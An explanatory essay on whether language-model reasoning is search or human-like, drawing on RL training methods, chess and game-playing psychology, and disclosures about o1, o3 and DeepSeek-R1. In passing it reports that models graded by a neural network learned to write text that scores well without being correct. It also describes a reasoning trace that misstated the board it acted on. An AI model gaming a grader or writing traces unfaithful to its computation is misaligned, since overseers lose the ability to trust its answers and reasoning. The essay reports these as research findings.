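# Is language model reasoning search or human-like thinking, and can the question be answered?

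## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies this way. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models have since reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which had been a famous open question in mathematics.

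Researchers agree that the working helps but disagree about what it is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents two views. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval", in which the extra text helps the model find a solution that resembles ones in its training data, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. Other researchers ask whether the working is a search, in which the model tries out possibilities, scores them and backtracks from the bad ones. Whether these answers conflict depends on what "search" and "human-like" mean, and on which part of the system each one describes.

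### How a reasoning model produces its text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the text around it. The vector for "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

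Developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large amount of existing text. After that, the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, normally don't change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the model as a function without memory. Whatever a later call needs from an earlier one has to be in the text. This gives intermediate writing a possible use, since a subtotal the model writes down becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

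Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. In 2022 researchers found that they could get a model to produce one by changing only the prompt. In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues recount, Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt instead of bare answers, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped. Having the model write several chains and choosing the most common final answer typically added another 10 to 20 percentage points.

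Reasoning models need no such prompting, because training has made them write out long working by default. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model attempts a problem, a simple program checks the answer, and the attempt earns a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. In the procedure described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model writes 16 attempts at each question. The training program then gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the right attempts, including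 their working, more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the program favors none of them.

DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by this method alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, although nobody had asked for length, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The reward depended on the final answer and a format rule (the working had to stand between two markers), not on the quality of the working. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, emphasizes that such training does not guarantee a correct trace. DeepSeek deliberately left the working free because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning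 might keep the model from finding better, non-human ones. But R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding working when training the finished R1, so some of the human tone of R1's traces is a design choice.

How much this training adds to the original model is still disputed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after the training. On 120 AIME problems, the original model scored 10.0% and the trained version scored 19.3%. The researchers then let the original model write, substituting the trained version's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%, recovering nine tenths of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright"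 recovered about a third. These results fit the view that training mostly steers abilities the model already had, but they don't prove it. Each substituted token changes the text that follows (the mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the original model's), and much of a skill may lie in a few key choices.

### What counts as search

A search has four ingredients: states, steps that lead from one state to another, an evaluation that scores states, and a choice rule that turns the scores into a decision. Take the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the state is the set of numbers still in hand. Subtracting 4 from 10 is a step, and it leaves 6, 9 and 13. The evaluation is a judgement of how promising 6, 9 and 13 look. The choice rule says whether to carry on from there, go back and try something else, or stop. (Carrying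 on is right: 13 − 9 is 4, and 6 × 4 is 24.)

Game-playing programs have had this design from the start. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, where one function looks ahead and another scores the positions it reaches. The positions form a search tree, whose breadth is the number of options at the first step and whose depth is the number of steps looked ahead. Trees grow quickly, since w options at each of d steps lead to w^d positions at the bottom. On an empty board of 36 squares, where the players may use any free square, there are more than 1.4 million possible sequences for the first four moves. Programs therefore stop at some depth and use a heuristic, a rough score such as the value of the pieces left on a chessboard.

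When there is an opponent, the choice rule has to allow for replies. Suppose a player can make move A or move B, with scores from that player's point of view:

| Move | Score at once | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Minimax backup scores a move by the position it leads to if both sides then play their best moves. By that rule, A is worth 1 and B is worth 3, so the player picks B. A myopic player scores a move only by the position immediately after it. Those scores are 5 for A and 3 for B, so the myopic player picks A.

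*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both rules exactly. Let h(s) be the heuristic score of state s. Under minimax, the value V(s) equals h(s) at the bottom of the tree. Higher up, V(s) is the largest value among the next states when the player is to move and the smallest when the opponent is. Under the myopic rule, V(s) is h(s) for the state right after the move, whatever lies below it. The paper also defines a blend of the two, in which a weight γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the deeper values count. In the example, the blend gives A a value of 5 − 4γ and B a value of 3 whatever γ is, so the choice changes from A to B once γ exceeds 1/2.

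Both players could write down the same tree, including the full strong reply to A, and one could still play A. We therefore can't infer a player's choice rule from the presence of look-ahead, or from moves on which the two rules agree. We can only tell the rules apart in positions like this one, where they pick different moves. The myopic chooser also generates options, scores them and takes the best, so it searches one step deep. Majority voting is harder to classify. It generates many complete attempts but counts the answers without scoring any of them, so it is search in a loose sense at most.

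### Where a search could take place

Search is easiest to find in the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. Tree of Thoughts, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, is an ordinary program that repeatedly calls a language model. In the Game of 24, one prompt asks the model for possible next steps and another asks it to rate the results. The program records the states, keeps the best ones and can back out of poor ones. It solved 74% of its puzzles. Anyone can read the code and see that the system as a whole searches, but the model inside it may only propose steps and rate the results.

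A search can also appear in the written text, when a model follows one option in its trace, drops it and tries another. Chen and colleagues convert such passages into trees. In one of their illustrations, from a board game, the trace covers the square (2,4) and possible replies at (1,3) and (2,2), and includes (0,3) without any follow-up. The resulting tree has a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2.

The search could also run in the network's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers while it computes a token, without appearing in the written text. Van Duijn and colleagues report a small case of looking ahead in the activations. When the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidates for the final rhyme were already active before the second line began, and suppressing the planned word changed the line. Holding candidates is part of a search, but it doesn't by itself show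 that the network scored them against each other.

The reasoning a language model writes can differ from the computation in its activations. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model playing noughts and crosses. In one case, the board had one O and six empty squares, but the model wrote that it had two O's and one empty square, and then chose an optimal move. The model therefore did not calculate that move from the board its trace described. One case on a nine-square board proves little about how the model did choose the move, because there are many ways to find a good one. But it does show that a search in the text and a search in the activations need separate evidence.

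Finally, search can happen during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards samples many attempts, checks them and strengthens the ones that pass, which is a search over whole solutions. A model might owe its habits to that search and do no searching when it answers a user, just as a chess player who has learned an opening from a book plays moves that came from someone else's long analysis.

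### What "human-like" could mean

In the weakest sense, a system is human-like if it gets the same results as people. R1-Zero with majority voting scored 86.7% on the AIME, well above the average human competitor. We can infer almost nothing from that score about how the model reached its answers, because a system can match people's results without working the way they do, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

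In a more demanding sense, a system's reasoning is human-like if it takes longer on the problems that people take longer on and makes mistakes where they do. The evidence can point both ways for the same model. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that language models, like people, are more inclined to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. They also report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. People's counting does not depend on the answer in this way. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and reasoning models do far better on such tasks, although van Duijn and colleagues say that the probability of the right answer as a piece of text still affects their accuracy and the length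 of their working.

In the strongest sense, a language model's reasoning is human-like if it follows the same procedure as human thinking, with the same kinds of steps applied to the same kinds of internal representation. We would expect two systems that share a procedure to share many errors. Shared errors are weaker evidence of a shared procedure, because different procedures can produce the same errors.

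The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels, and this distinction helps to separate these claims. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Ku and colleagues repeat one of Marr's examples, the cash register. Its total doesn't depend on the order of the items, and one can know this from arithmetic without opening the machine. Nor does the procedure determine the hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that one sorting algorithm can run as Python code on a laptop, as C++ on another computer, or as a person sorting index cards by hand.

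"Same results" is thus a claim at the computational level, and "same procedure" is a claim at the algorithmic level. Effort and errors are evidence about the procedure, and psychologists have long used reaction times and mistakes this way. For language models, the middle, algorithmic level is the hard one to understand. Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the chips, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, but still cannot tell from these what procedure the trained network follows on a given problem.

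### Two questions behind the dispute

Much of the argument mixes two questions: what the system is really doing, and which description of it is useful for predicting its behaviour. Kambhampati insists on the first, telling Quanta Magazine that in science "you have to actually understand what the current thing does". Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what the systems can do. His remark concerns the usefulness of the machines, but we can also judge descriptions of them by their usefulness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this approach systematic with three "stances" for predicting a system's behaviour. Someone deciding when to rely on a reasoning model needs a description that predicts where it will fail, and may not care whether the description matches the inner workings.

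A description can predict what a system does and still be wrong about how the system does it. Imagine a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up a stored minimax move for each position. Describing it as a minimax player predicts every move but gets its procedure wrong, because the program never looks ahead. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues similarly that an explanation of human thought in terms of symbols and rules can be useful at the computational level even if it is wrong at the algorithmic level. The two questions are still related. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that one wants the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things", and a description that gets the procedure right deserves more trust on problems nobody has tried yet.

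"Search or thinking?" is therefore several questions, and the answer to more than one of them can be yes at once. If a language model shares people's bias towards agreeable conclusions and runs inside Tree of Thoughts, the resulting system searches and makes human-like errors. A model can also be the product of a search in training and write working that reads like a good student's. The lookup program neither searches nor thinks like a human, as far as its procedure goes. If a model did compare lines of play in its activations, that could make it more like a human expert, since people also look ahead. Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, puts search at the centre of its account of problem-solving, including human problem-solving.

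## Is human problem-solving itself a search?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first computer models of human thought, believed that people solve problems by searching. Anyone who asks whether a language model searches or thinks like a person assumes that people do something else. Newell and Simon developed their theory in the book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) and summarized it in their Turing lecture as the "heuristic search hypothesis". They propose that a problem-solver generates symbol structures, such as equations or chess positions, and keeps modifying them until one passes the test for a solution.

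Newell and Simon's simplest example is an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. One could solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 by trying numbers until one fits, but Newell and Simon would not call that intelligent. Someone who knows algebra compares the equation with the form the answer should have, "X = a number", and removes the differences. Subtracting the unwanted 2X from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15, and subtracting the unwanted 3 gives 3X = 12, so X is 4. Newell and Simon still count this technique, called means-ends analysis, as search, even though each equation leads to only one next equation.

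On this view, a solver that knows more has to search less, so the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. But the definition is very wide. If a tree with a single branch counts as a search, so does almost any step-by-step solution, and saying that people search tells us little. We learn more by finding out how many options they consider, how far ahead they look and how they choose which options to consider.

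Newell and Simon's evidence came largely from think-aloud records, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. They used such records to develop many of the mechanisms of the General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957 that used means-ends analysis. Psychologists then compared the programs' behavior with people's. The records are a weaker test of the theory because they were also a source of it. They also capture only what is slow enough to put into words, so they may make thinking look more like a series of deliberate steps than it is.

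### What chess masters see and what they calculate

The most famous think-aloud records come from chess. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, recounts experiments from 1938 to 1943 in which he showed players, including two world champions, an unfamiliar position from a real game. He asked them to choose a move as if they were in a tournament and to say their thoughts aloud. As de Groot expected, the masters chose better moves than the weaker players. He also expected them to calculate deeper, but they did not.

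Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, summarize de Groot's finding that masters looked at about as many possibilities as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but looked at the right ones, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad moves. Newell and Simon add that grandmasters seldom explore more than 100 branches. The chess programs of the 1970s sometimes explored a million or more.

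Chase and Simon then studied how masters find the right moves so quickly. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. In a further test, he recognized four of nine positions but rebuilt those hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he was not just remembering particular games either.

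Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". If short-term memory holds about five chunks and each contains four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces. Newell and Simon estimate that a master needs to have stored around 50,000 patterns. The patterns also suggest moves. In terms of the four ingredients of search, recognition could supply the steps worth considering and so leave the player few lines to calculate. The evidence for this is indirect, because Chase and Simon asked players to remember positions, not to choose moves, and they tested only three players.

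Later studies have also qualified the finding that masters search no deeper than weaker players. De Groot's main comparison was between five grandmasters and five players of expert strength, and a difference in depth is hard to detect when even the weaker group is strong. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched deeper, faster and more. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results still supported his overall conclusions. Masters seem to calculate a lot when a position demands it and much less otherwise.

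### Measuring how far people look ahead

Chess is so complex that researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a smaller game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so there is plenty of room to look ahead, but its rules are simple enough for a computer model of a human player.

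The model scores a position using a weighted count of features, such as three pieces in a row. It then builds a tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that looks best for both sides. If one move scores 2.3 and another 1.8, the model first expands the opponent's replies to the higher-scoring move. If one of those replies lowers that move's value to 0.3, the model switches to the other move. It also drops low-scoring moves and randomly overlooks some features to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the weights, the size of the tree and the rate of oversights to each person.

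In games between 40 people, the model picked the exact move a person made 41% of the time, tested on moves the researchers had not used to fit it. They compared it with 22 other models and could not predict people's choices well without tree search. Predicting moves doesn't establish how people choose them, as the noughts-and-crosses program with its stored answers shows, so the researchers also checked how long people took and where they looked. The model's search trees predicted thinking times with an average correlation of 0.35. In a smaller experiment with ten players, the squares people looked at matched the squares the model's search visited, with a correlation of 0.54. These correlations are moderate, but there is no obvious reason why a model without search would produce them.

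To study learning, the researchers had 30 people play over five sessions. The players' estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a ply per session, where a ply is one move by one player. They also overlooked less. Their playing strength rose by a total of 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

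The best-fitting depth for human players was 4 to 6 plies, whereas the written traces of language models playing the same game averaged 1.78 by Chen and colleagues' count. The human figure is less certain than the finding that depth grows with expertise. It is higher than what players reported and what earlier studies found. The model of human play plans its later moves only loosely, because random noise builds up along each line, and it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell but still grew with expertise.

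Pattern recognition may also matter, since the stronger players were better at remembering the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in these features quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe the game as relatively simple. The relative importance of search and pattern recognition may differ in chess, which has many more patterns to learn.

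### Playing a game for the first time

People also have to act in situations where they have no experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. The games were variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. In some, the player who completes a line loses.

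The researchers' model, the Intuitive Gamer, follows the myopic rule with some randomness added. It looks one step ahead, scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen. To judge whether a game is fair, the model simulates about six games against itself, choosing every move this way. Each simulated game may run to the end, so the model can estimate how a game is likely to go without comparing long lines of play.

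In one experiment, 238 people judged the likely outcomes of games from the rules and a picture of the empty board. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for 81% of the variation in their average judgments, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that looked about five steps ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way accounted for 65%. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree from many trial continuations and concentrates on the promising branches, accounted for 60%, and random play for 47%. People's judgments were thus closer to a weak player's than to a strong player's.

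In another experiment, 302 people played some of the games against each other, playing each game only once. The Intuitive Gamer was again best at predicting their moves. On a typical move, it gave the person's chosen square about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. Its predictions were less accurate in games where completing a line loses, and in noughts and crosses, which people already knew. Towards the end of a game, deeper models did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer.

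The two studies support the claim that people look further ahead as they gain experience. They don't show that people start with one step and learn to look five or six ahead, because van Opheusden and colleagues' players already had an estimated depth of about 5 in their first session. People are unlikely to go from one step to five within an hour, so part of the gap between the studies probably comes from differences in their models and games. In both studies, people compare options by their likely results, even when they look only one step ahead. Collins and colleagues caution that their games all belong to a familiar type, and that reasoning in other kinds of game may not be so shallow.

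### An argument from a chess combination

In *Reasoning is not search*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a chess player who writes as p.b. argues that human reasoning mostly works by finding constraints rather than by search. The post's example is a sequence of moves from one of p.b.'s own games.

P.b., playing Black, was behind in material and short of time, but had a rook and a bishop aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king. Another of p.b.'s rooks stood in the bishop's way. White was about to block the attack by putting a bishop on g3, so p.b. had to move the obstructing rook at once. Most of its moves would let White check with the queen on h3 and then block. Only three prevented this, and one of those still let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. P.b. chose to sacrifice the rook by moving it to h5, where White's queen took it.

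The other rook then captured the pawn on g2 with check, and the king had to move into the corner, on the same diagonal as p.b.'s bishop. Now any move of the rook would uncover a check from the bishop. White could block most of these checks by advancing the f2 pawn to f3, so the rook had to capture that pawn. The king stepped out of the corner, and the rook drove it back with a check from g2.

P.b. could now uncover the bishop's check again, but White had one defense left, which was to move a rook to f3, where the queen on h5 would protect it. P.b.'s next move therefore had to block the queen's path to f3, and only moving the rook to g4 did so, since g4 lies between h5 and f3. White put the rook on f3 anyway, and the bishop captured it with checkmate.

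At each turn, p.b. worked out what the next move had to achieve and then found a move that achieved it, which left hardly anything to search. The constraints on a move could also come from outside the board, such as a shortage of time. P.b. concludes that existing game-playing programs replace this kind of reasoning with brute force, and suspects that brute force will not be enough for open-ended problems.

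A commenter objected that ordinary search programs can also examine very little of the tree. They use alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. In the earlier example, move B was worth 3 after the best reply. If the program has examined B and then finds a reply that reduces A to 1, it can ignore all other replies to A. A program that happens to look at the best moves first can skip most of the tree, and if it stops as soon as it finds a good enough move, it may skip nearly all of it.

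P.b. replied that people narrow the options by using structure specific to the problem, which may be entirely new, and that no pruning method comes close to this. Arithmetic gives the reply some support. With 30 options at each of 6 steps, a full tree ends in 729 million positions. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning has to examine about 54,000 of them to be certain of the best move. A grandmaster who looks at 100 branches must be leaving out most moves without refuting them.

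But this doesn't show that p.b. wasn't searching. To know that most checks fail to the pawn move, p.b. had to imagine a check, imagine White's answer and judge the result. These are the steps of a search, applied to very few moves. It also helped that several of White's replies were forced. Programs that solve problems by constraints commonly search too. They try a value, rule out whatever conflicts with it, and go back if nothing remains. The example is also one player's account of one game, written months afterwards, so it may leave out lines p.b. considered and forgot. P.b.'s claim that human-like reasoning is not search "as implemented in these systems" is narrower than the title.

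### What "human-like" can be contrasted with

Newell and Simon's lecture contains a problem that is harder for their own theory to explain. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes cover it exactly if each covers two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program could try every arrangement, but that would take an enormous amount of time. The missing corners are the same color, and each domino covers one light and one dark square, so someone who notices this can tell that the answer is no without trying any arrangement.

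Newell and Simon suggest that people are still searching, but through possible ways of describing the problem instead of possible arrangements. They also admit that how anyone finds a good description was "largely unexplored territory". If the idea about colors comes to someone suddenly, there may be no sign that they generated and rejected other descriptions, so calling the process a search would assume the theory without confirming it.

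Human thinking differs clearly from brute enumeration. Nobody goes through a million chess positions before moving, and a system that had to would not be reasoning as people do, even if it chose the same moves. Human thinking differs much less from selective search. Chess masters examine a few lines that their knowledge suggests, practised players of four-in-a-row look several moves ahead, and p.b.'s combination follows one narrow line for eleven moves, counting both sides.

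Shallow planning alone would not make a language model unlike people, since people playing a game for the first time seem to look only one step ahead. A useful comparison has to be with people of similar experience. It also has to cover how the model selects the options it considers, because chess masters differ most from the chess programs of the 1970s in how they select moves to consider.

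## Evidence from how the systems are built

A chess program's source code shows whether it searches, because some lines generate moves and others score them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and previewed o3 that December, but did not publish the design of either. Outsiders had to guess the designs from the models' results, and two well-informed people guessed differently.

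### Guessing how o1 and o3 worked

François Chollet based his guess on ARC-AGI, a test he created that consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their matching output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized solutions should help little. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

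In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model is a store of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model runs it. Such a model fails on a new kind of puzzle because it would have to combine pieces it knows into a program it has never seen. Since o3 solved such puzzles, Chollet inferred that it searches through possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program in plain language. He suggested that the search might resemble the Monte Carlo tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a second model presumably judging the candidates. He said this was speculation. He also thought such a search explained why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

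But ARC Prize's own figures suggest a simpler explanation of the cost, which is that the extra money bought more samples, not a longer search within each one. With 6 samples for each of 100 puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens, and with 1,024 samples it used 5.7 billion. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample. On a further 400 public puzzles, the samples were shorter in the expensive setting. ARC Prize did not report how the 1,024 samples were turned into an answer. Nor can we tell from the totals whether 56,000 tokens were one long chain or many short branches. One long chain is quite possible, since DeepSeek let R1-Zero write single chains of up to 65,536 tokens late in its training.

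The high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into the test's colors, though nobody had told it about the colors. They concluded that its training data contained plenty of ARC material. If that was also true of o3, the puzzles may have been less new to it than Chollet's argument requires. The o3 that OpenAI released publicly in April 2025 was a different version.

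A third piece of evidence was OpenAI's launch chart for o1, which showed accuracy on the AIME rising in a straight line as the computing power spent on each answer grew exponentially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) points out that Ryan Greenblatt had found the same shape using a search that anyone could inspect. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC puzzle, tested them on the puzzle's examples with ordinary code, and scored 43%. If a fifth of the puzzles need about 10 attempts, another fifth about 100 and another fifth about 1,000, every tenfold increase in attempts adds 20 percentage points, which produces the straight line.

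Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, had at first believed that o1 searched too. He thought that it scored possible next steps while it answered and looked one step deep. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he asked whether one long chain of thought, from a model trained by reinforcement learning, could have produced the same chart. He realized that it could, if OpenAI had sampled many responses and sorted them by length. Suppose testers give a model the same problem 100 times, let it write as much as it likes, and get these (invented) results:

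| Length in tokens | Responses | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 20 points each time the response length doubles. If the testers average the results over many problems, accuracy plotted against computing power on a logarithmic scale forms a straight line. But nobody set the length of any response, and no software compared branches. The line rises because longer responses to the same problem are more often right. That could happen if training had taught the model to check its work, since a response that catches a mistake is both longer and more likely to be right.

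Testers have to sort the responses by length carefully, though, because reasoning models write more on hard problems. DeepSeek's R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. If testers pooled the responses to all the problems, the groups of long responses would come mostly from hard problems, so accuracy might fall with length. Lambert therefore asks for enough responses to each problem.

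He had other reasons for doubting that o1 searched. Language doesn't divide neatly into steps that a program can branch on and check. And when his team ran Tulu 3's reinforcement learning for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one response, even though the training used no tree search. He still didn't know what OpenAI had done, but the chart couldn't settle the matter, because a search and a single long chain can both produce it.

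### What DeepSeek disclosed

In January 2025, DeepSeek published its training method for R1, which scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per problem, against 79.2% for o1. R1's training added to R1-Zero's rewards for right answers and format a reward for keeping to one language and rewards from models that judged helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these rewards graded the individual steps of a solution. So a developer could match o1's score with one long chain of thought and without the machinery Chollet had imagined. OpenAI may still have used a different method, since two designs can reach the same score.

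DeepSeek had also tried tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a method inspired by AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The team prompted the model to separate its reasoning steps with tags, so that the software could treat each step as a move. A Monte Carlo tree search then searched for answers, guided by a value model, a second network that estimates how promising a partial solution is. The team trained both networks on the solutions the search found and repeated the cycle. A similar cycle had made AlphaGo steadily stronger.

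Tree search did not work for DeepSeek's language model, for two reasons. First, there were too many possibilities. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node of the tree, and the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. Second, the value model guided every step of the search, so its mistakes affected everything that followed, and it is hard to train a network to judge a half-finished proof reliably. The value model could improve only if the search found better solutions, which didn't happen without a better value model.

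These difficulties concern two of the four ingredients of search, the steps and the evaluation. In chess, the rules define the steps, and the final result gives a firm basis for the evaluation. In a written argument, it is often unclear where one step ends, let alone whether it was a good one. DeepSeek had the same problems when it tried to reward individual steps directly. It also found that models graded by a neural network learn to write text that scores well without being right.

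DeepSeek's researchers say that tree search can improve a language model's answers when a good value model is already available, but they could not use it to keep improving the model itself. They caution that their failures do not rule out the approach.

### Tree search during training

A few months later, another group got tree search to help in training. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that had already had some reinforcement learning. They thought ordinary training explores too little because it samples complete attempts and often misses important steps. Their program has the model propose several versions of the next step, adds them to a tree, and repeats this until some branches reach a final answer.

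A checker then marks each final answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the program passes the mark back up the branch, giving more of it to later steps. If the fourth step of a branch is a correct final answer, the first three steps get 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If every answer is wrong, the program picks the branch on which the model was most confident and trains the model against it. To decide where to grow the tree next, the program compares all the unfinished branches at once on how well each branch's parent has done, how uncertain the model was, and how deep the branch already is.

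This design avoids some of the problems DeepSeek had. The scores come from checked answers, so no separate value model needs training. Tree search takes a lot of computing, so Wu and colleagues use it only on hard problems, typically those the model fails in all four ordinary attempts. They also store the solutions they find so they don't have to search for them again. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size, and needed 5.7 times less computing time than simply training for longer.

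The two results are compatible. DeepSeek was trying to improve its model through repeated cycles of search guided by a learned value model, while Wu and colleagues used search with checked answers to give extra help on hard problems. DeepSearch uses the search tree during training, and the finished model can write its answer straight through, as R1 does.

A reader of Lambert's post suggested how this could mislead. During training, a developer could generate many answers, pick the best with a scoring model, and then write a chain of thought that starts with a rejected answer and "naturally" changes course to the better one. A model trained on such chains would write what looks like backtracking, but the real comparison of alternatives would have happened earlier, when the developer made the training data. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but someone who saw only the finished model's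 text would have trouble telling whether it had.

### New abilities or more frequent successes

If training mostly makes a model's good attempts more frequent, then its solutions come mainly from the original model and from sampling. If training instead adds abilities, such as noticing an error and recovering from it, then the finished model is more plausibly doing something new when it answers. The token-swapping experiment by Zhang and colleagues supported the first view but did not prove it.

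One reason to expect the first view to be at least partly right is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model happens to produce. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success, so over many groups there will be successes to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, right answers will almost never appear in training. Wu and colleagues set out to overcome this limitation, and they cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues to support the point that direct sampling can restrict exploration.

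A score from single attempts can exaggerate what training has added. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on one attempt, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. If training raises the 2% to 80%, the single-attempt score rises enormously, even though the original model could already find the solution. A fair comparison gives each model many attempts.

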